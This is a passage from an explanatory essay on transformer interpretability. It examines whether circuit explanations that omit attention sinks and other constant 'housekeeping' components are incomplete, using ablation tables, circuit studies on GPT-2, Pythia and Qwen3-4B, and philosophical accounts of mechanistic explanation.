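Here $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The team compared training with and without the penalty at three model sizes and for three designs: standard attention, a learned softmax term and gated attention. The penalty raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points. This consistency suggests that models can make better use of their heads, but the gains are small, and prediction error on held-out text fell by only 0.1% to 0.7%. Gated models also use their heads unevenly, so removing the sink doesn't by itself bring idle heads into use.

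The two views are compatible, because a head that contributes almost nothing to a trained model may still be able to learn something useful. Pruning measures what the model loses without the head, and retraining measures what the head could do with different weights.

### Work and maintenance in the same part

To count heads by category, researchers have to place each head in one category, but a head can do task work at one position and nothing at the next, or even both at once. Yoo and colleagues argue that attending to a sink adds its value vector to every token's output, as a shared bias that the model uses. When they rotated the heads' outputs at other tokens towards that vector, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three tests, and attention to the sink fell. When they zeroed the largest channel of the sink's keys, most of the sink disappeared and accuracy on a video benchmark fell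 from 65.8% to 61.3%. The second result is ambiguous, because heads that can no longer use the sink may add noise whether or not the sink's value vector matters.

One could try to count parts of a head's output instead of whole heads, by splitting the output $o(x)$ on input $x$ into its average and the rest:

$$o(x) = \bar o + \big(o(x)-\bar o\big)$$

The average is constant, but some of it isn't housekeeping, as the outlier channels that favor frequent words show. The varying part also includes some housekeeping, since outliers that rescale other channels may have to vary between tokens.

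The definition of a sink causes similar trouble. Yoo and colleagues applied two published criteria to Qwen2.5-Omni. The criterion for massive activations typically picks out one token per layer. The other, designed for models that process images, selects tokens with large normalized values in a few known channels. In deep layers it labels most tokens as sinks, including the patches that show the object a question is about. Fu and colleagues suggest counting every token that has both high attention and a short value vector. That would catch sinks beyond the first token but miss sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, such as the broadcast sinks in vision transformers.

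Ablating heads one at a time can also miss heads that matter. If two heads can substitute for each other, removing either one does no harm, so both look idle even when the model needs one of them. Zeroing many heads together catches some of these cases, but the result then depends on which heads are zeroed together.

All the head counts also leave out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a typical transformer's parameters. These blocks do both task work and housekeeping, such as writing massive activations, and none of the measures here separates the two.

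## Whether an explanation that omits housekeeping is incomplete

The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small has seven classes of attention head, all of which handle names. None of them serves to absorb spare attention or maintain a constant in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues didn't deliberately exclude such parts. The usual methods for finding circuits ignore what a part does identically on every prompt, so they leave out parts whose contribution is constant.

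### What each method does with a constant

Let $c$ be a component's average output over some reference text. Its output on input $x$ is then

$$o(x) = c + v(x),$$

where $v(x)$ averages zero. The methods differ in what they put in place of this output.

| Method | Replacement | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Patching from another prompt $x'$ | $c + v(x')$ | $v(x') - v(x)$ |
| Mean ablation | $c$ | $-v(x)$ |
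| Zero ablation | $0$ | $-c - v(x)$ |

Part of a component's output may be a constant that is the same on every input. It cancels in patching because both runs contain it, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Of these methods, only zero ablation removes it, so the choice of method can change how important a component looks.

| Component | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Average | Change, zero ablation | Change, mean ablation | Change, patching |
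|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| N | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| G | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

By absolute effect size, component H ranks first under zero ablation, second under mean ablation and last under patching. H's output might depend on sentence length, for example, which varies across texts but is the same in these two prompts. Later blocks in a real network could magnify or shrink the changes made by each intervention, but they can't produce an effect if the change is zero.

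Housekeeping that varies with the input doesn't cancel in this way. For instance, patching can detect heads that erase an earlier signal, because their output depends on that signal.

For mean ablation, the reference text determines what counts as constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the average contains no information about whether a name has appeared twice. Averaging over ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, in which one name repeats, would have kept this information, which is central to the task. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

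Attribution patching, which makes it practical to score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, has the same problem. It multiplies a gradient by the change in a component's output between the two prompts, so a constant output scores zero, however sensitive later components are to it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. This recovers edges whose gradient vanishes on the clean prompt, but a constant output still scores zero.

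### How circuit studies test completeness

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when the circuit $C$ runs normally and every head outside it stays at its mean. Let $M$ be the whole model. Wang and colleagues then define their three criteria as follows:

- A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Theirs has a gap of 0.46, compared with a full logit difference of 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the performance.
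- It is complete if $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of its own nodes. In other words, damaging the circuit and damaging the model in the same way should have the same effect.
- It is minimal if, for every node $n$ in it, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{n\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect backup parts that a circuit leaves out. When the researchers knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The finished circuit includes those backups and meets the criterion when $K$ is a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst $K$ still found a gap of 3.09.

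Now consider a head whose output never changes. Its mean equals its output, so knocking it out has no effect on $F$. A circuit that omits the head loses nothing in faithfulness or completeness, while a circuit that includes it fails minimality, because the head makes no difference for any $K$. Taken together, the criteria require researchers to leave constant parts out. (This assumes that the head's output also stays constant when other parts are missing, which isn't true of backup heads.)

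The 87% therefore describes the circuit together with the average output of every other head, and with the feed-forward blocks and normalization working as usual. The constants also remain in tests that replace activations on the other edges with those from a corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues use such a test and scale the result so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit, which still has all the model's constants, scores 0.

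*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition, in which a circuit is complete if removing it severely damages the model. The paper describes circuits in terms of logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an "ADDER" sums them. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run finds every input of an AND gate but can miss inputs of an OR gate, and copying clean activations into a corrupted run does the reverse. Chen and colleagues combine the two directions to find the inputs of both gates.

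Their method should work for backup parts, but it doesn't help with constant ones. A sink that a head depends on is like an AND input that is always on. The corrupted prompt leaves it on, so copying its activations in either direction changes nothing. Removing the circuit doesn't reveal that the sink was left out either. An AND gate stops working when it loses any one input, so removing a circuit that contains only the text-dependent input does as much damage as removing one that also contains the sink.

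### Edges from sink heads in 75 circuits

Discovered circuits sometimes contain sink heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The tokens came from four frequency bands or from a mixed control set, with three extractions for each model and condition. They found the circuits with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect.

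In two of the models, the researchers removed all the edges belonging to heads that attend mainly to BOS. For comparison, they removed the same number of random edges.

| Model | Full circuit | Without BOS-sink edges | Without random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 89.9% | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.0% | 76.7% | 3.4% |

Removing the sink edges lowers accuracy by 67.5 points in the smaller model and 19.3 in the larger, compared with 89.0 and 92.6 for random edges. The loss is similar for rare and common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the sink edges suppress competing signals and don't carry the token the model has to copy. They attribute the difference between the models to smaller models having fewer redundant pathways. However, they ran out of memory for the two largest models, so the trend is based on only two data points.

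These losses are substantial, but they probably don't come from removing constant housekeeping. In the study's main experiments, removing an edge means replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt, which leaves any constant part unchanged. If the researchers did the same here, all of the damage comes from the part of the sink heads' output that varies with the text. ACDC would also have discarded these edges if their activations had been constant. The most likely explanation is that a head can attend mostly to BOS on average and still do something useful at a few positions, as active-dormant heads do.

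ACDC also selects sink heads less consistently than other heads. Heads that appear in the circuits for every frequency band are much less likely than the rest to be sink heads (odds ratios between 0.10 and 0.38) and more likely to attend to the previous token. This would happen if many sink heads had effects close to the cutoff, because small differences between runs would then decide whether ACDC keeps them.

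Another experiment in the same study tests more directly what the circuits depend on. The researchers kept the circuits fixed and changed the activations on all the other edges. With activations from corrupted prompts, the four larger models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. With mean activations, accuracy across all five models was between 14% and 68%. With zeros, it fell below 1% in the three largest models.

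Zeroing most of a network's edges is a harsh test, and much of the damage must be what Li and Janson call spoofing. But the researchers also tested a version where every component in the circuit kept all its outgoing connections, including those that ACDC had discarded. With all other connections set to zero, the three largest models scored between 35% and 90%. Much of what the circuits lacked therefore came from components already in them. Activations from the wrong prompt were good enough on those same connections, so what the connections supply must depend little on the particular prompt.

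Housekeeping can't contribute just a constant, because then substituting the mean activation would have worked as well as substituting a corrupted one. The mean may have worked less well because an average of varied vectors is shorter than a typical one, so normalization would make everything else in the residual stream larger than usual.

### A circuit that does better than its model

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a circuit in which a sink has an explicit role. The task is to label sentences from examples in the prompt, where the labels are arbitrary words such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In Qwen3-4B, the model does this in four steps:

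1. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the label token that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them.
3. If no label has appeared twice, the readers attend mainly to the first position and copy nothing in particular. A repeated label produces a signal that lowers the sink's attention logit, which lets the readers turn to the labels.
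4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favor.

To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final position with its output on another prompt of the same kind. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The intact model's margin is 0.55 for symbol-like labels and 1.14 for rare words.

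| Heads kept | Change in margin, symbol labels | Change in margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |

The 79-head circuit keeps about half of the margin for symbols and three-fifths for rare words. Most of the loss comes from replacing heads in the first 20 layers. Replacing the unnamed heads in the last eight layers raises the margin, by 0.09 for symbols and 0.17 for rare words, because on balance these heads suppress the answer. When the circuit also includes the 110 further heads that the researchers found in a later experiment, it does much better than the full model.

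Gao and Gao conclude that the larger circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, and it seems to contain everything that helps the model find the answer. By Wang and colleagues' measure, however, it is less faithful than the smaller circuit. Its distance from the intact model is 0.89 rather than 0.28 for symbols and 1.26 rather than 0.47 for rare words, so using it to predict the model's confidence would give badly wrong results.

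The omitted late heads may not be doing housekeeping. The replacement values came from similar prompts, so they would have preserved a constant push against the answer. The heads' restraint on the answer must therefore vary between prompts, as it does in the named brake heads and in the heads of the Mary-and-John circuit that lower the correct name's score. Still, the result shows that a circuit can perform the task well and yet lack parts that matter.

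The test also depends heavily on the reference text. When Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over natural text, the margin fell to −0.88 for symbols and −0.79 for rare words. Keeping a random set of heads, or none, gave about the same result.

Averages over natural text still contain whatever is constant across all text, so the circuit didn't fail for lack of housekeeping constants. It may have needed information that is constant only in prompts of this format, such as the fact that a label comes next. Gao and Gao point out that the natural-text averages are also 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs, which pushes the residual stream into a state the late layers have never received. Either way, averages over matching prompts supply something that the circuit diagram doesn't show.

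### Components and background conditions

Philosophers of science have long debated which parts of a system belong in an explanation of what it does. In a 2007 book on neuroscience, Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part is a component of the mechanism if changing the part changes the behavior and engaging the behavior changes the part. A part that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

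The test is meant to separate components from background conditions. A person can't remember anything without a heartbeat, but asking someone to recall a word barely changes their heartbeat. By this standard, the heart is a background condition for memory and not part of its mechanism.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall Craver's example of the opposite pattern. Blood flow in the brain changes when someone performs a mental task, but preventing the change wouldn't stop them from performing the task, so Craver excludes the blood flow too. The examples in this debate come from biology and machinery, but parts of transformers show the same patterns.

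| Part | Changing it changes the behavior | The behavior changes it | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy names | Yes | Yes | A neuron that makes a worm back away from a touch |
| Massive activations | Yes, if zeroed | Hardly | Heartbeat |
| Image content of registers in small DINOv2 models | Hardly | Yes | Blood flow |

Massive activations pass half of the test. Craver, Glennan and Povich say in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that such cases are indeterminate. They also give an example that supports the opposite conclusion from the heartbeat. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the axle that the pedals turn. Pedaling doesn't change the bracket and nobody can drive the bicycle by manipulating it, but pedaling doesn't move the bicycle without it. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component and argue that every mechanism needs stable structures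 of this kind, which experiments miss because the structures must not change while the mechanism runs.

The heart and the bracket give the same experimental results, so something else has to distinguish them. For Craver and colleagues, a component is whatever lies causally between the input and the output. The bracket takes part in the events between pedaling and moving, whereas the heart arguably supports the brain from outside.

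On this view, massive activations and sinks are components, because the model computes them from the prompt and uses them to produce the answer. A background condition would be something like the computer's power supply.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised account never identifies anything as a non-component, so it can't separate good explanations from bad ones. They also argue that "causally between" has no clear meaning that fits the proposed experiments. The first objection is especially serious for transformers, where almost every vector lies on some path from the input tokens to the logits. If all these vectors count as components, the full list of components for any behavior includes nearly the whole network.

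A good explanation then has to leave some components out. Critics of mechanistic explanation have long complained that it implies more detail is always better, although scientists routinely omit details. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that view and accepts that omitting details is often legitimate for practical reasons. Defenders have also replied that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, or why one thing happened rather than another. This suggests that whether housekeeping belongs in an explanation depends on what someone wants explained.

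### Why one answer and not another

If we ask why GPT-2 answered "Mary" and not "John", anything that is the same whichever name is correct can't explain the difference. Patching tests for this kind of difference, so constants should cancel out. Replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their means leaves its predictions intact, which shows that their exact values don't distinguish one answer from another in practice.

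Circuits that leave out housekeeping can also correctly predict a model's mistakes. In the circuit Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-2 finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice. So they repeated the right name too, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the drink. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

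Omitting the details of housekeeping can even make an explanation more informative. Saying that a circuit works as long as the massive activations are near their usual values covers more cases than giving their exact values on one prompt.

This defense fails when the two cases differ in their housekeeping. In the in-context learning circuit, one strong reader head gives the sink 21% of its attention when labels repeat and 91% when none does. Gao and Gao took prompts without repeated labels, switched off the heads that detect repetition, and added the repeat signal by hand. The reader head's attention to the sink fell to 37%, and the margin rose by 0.58. Removing the signal from only the readers' queries undid about a quarter of that rise. An explanation of why the model uses its examples on one prompt and not on another therefore has to mention the sink.

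The explanation also has to mention what controls the sink, which depends on training. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. When copying a label was always correct, no repeat signal developed. When they made the labels unpredictable on prompts without repetition, four of five training runs learned the task, and all four developed the signal.

### How the model works at all

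Someone who wants to know how a model does a task at all could try to build a working copy from the explanation. Gao and Gao did this by setting the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand. They had to give the reader heads a fixed key at the first position, because without a sink these heads could not stay inactive. With the sink, the heads put 67% of their attention on the first position when no label repeated and 2% when one did. A description of only the heads that match and copy labels would not have been enough to build this model.

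The description must include some way for a head to add nothing, but this need not be an attention sink, since models trained with explicit gates predict text about as well with few sinks. An explanation of how transformers in general could do the task can therefore leave out the first token's short value vector, but an explanation of how Qwen3-4B does it must include it.

Unusual inputs are a second reason to include housekeeping, because a part that is constant on the tested prompts may not be constant elsewhere. Gao and Gao modeled the share of attention that a reader gives to the matching labels as

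$$\frac{A}{A + S + U}, \qquad A = n\,e^{L}, \qquad S = e^{L_{\text{sink}}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching labels, $L$ is the logit of each, and $L_{\text{sink}}$ is the sink's logit. $U$ accounts for the remaining tokens, with 1 for each label that doesn't match, because its logit counts as 0, and a fixed amount for all the others. The researchers fitted the constants for each head on prompts with 12 examples. The formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads on those prompts, and it also worked fairly well with one example per class.

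The formula failed with 18 examples. Its median error was 0.15, about twice the limit set in advance, and nearly all its predictions were too high. The formula assumed that the sink's logit was constant, which would make the sink's share of attention fall as more labels competed with it. In the strongest readers, however, the share stayed at 34% to 36% regardless of the number of labels. Prompts of a single length couldn't distinguish a constant share from a constant logit.

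Removing the sink can cause larger failures. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with BOS always first, and it predicts text far worse without BOS. Someone who studied a circuit found in that model with BOS present could not predict this failure from the circuit.

The case for including housekeeping is strongest when researchers say that a circuit is sufficient by itself. In the three largest Pythia models, the circuits score 88% or more when the other edges carry activations from corrupted prompts, but less than 1% when those edges are set to zero. Zeros exaggerate how much the circuits depend on the other edges, but the high scores support only the weaker claim that a circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network behaves normally.

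Researchers could make that condition explicit with little extra work. The heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, so the averages of the omitted heads in that layer sum to one vector at each position. For the Mary-and-John circuit, researchers could publish the resulting 12 vectors per position as part of the circuit. The vectors wouldn't explain why the model needs these constants, and they would be valid only for the sentence templates used to compute the averages. Sentences of a different form would need new vectors, and comparing the two sets would show how constant the omitted part is.
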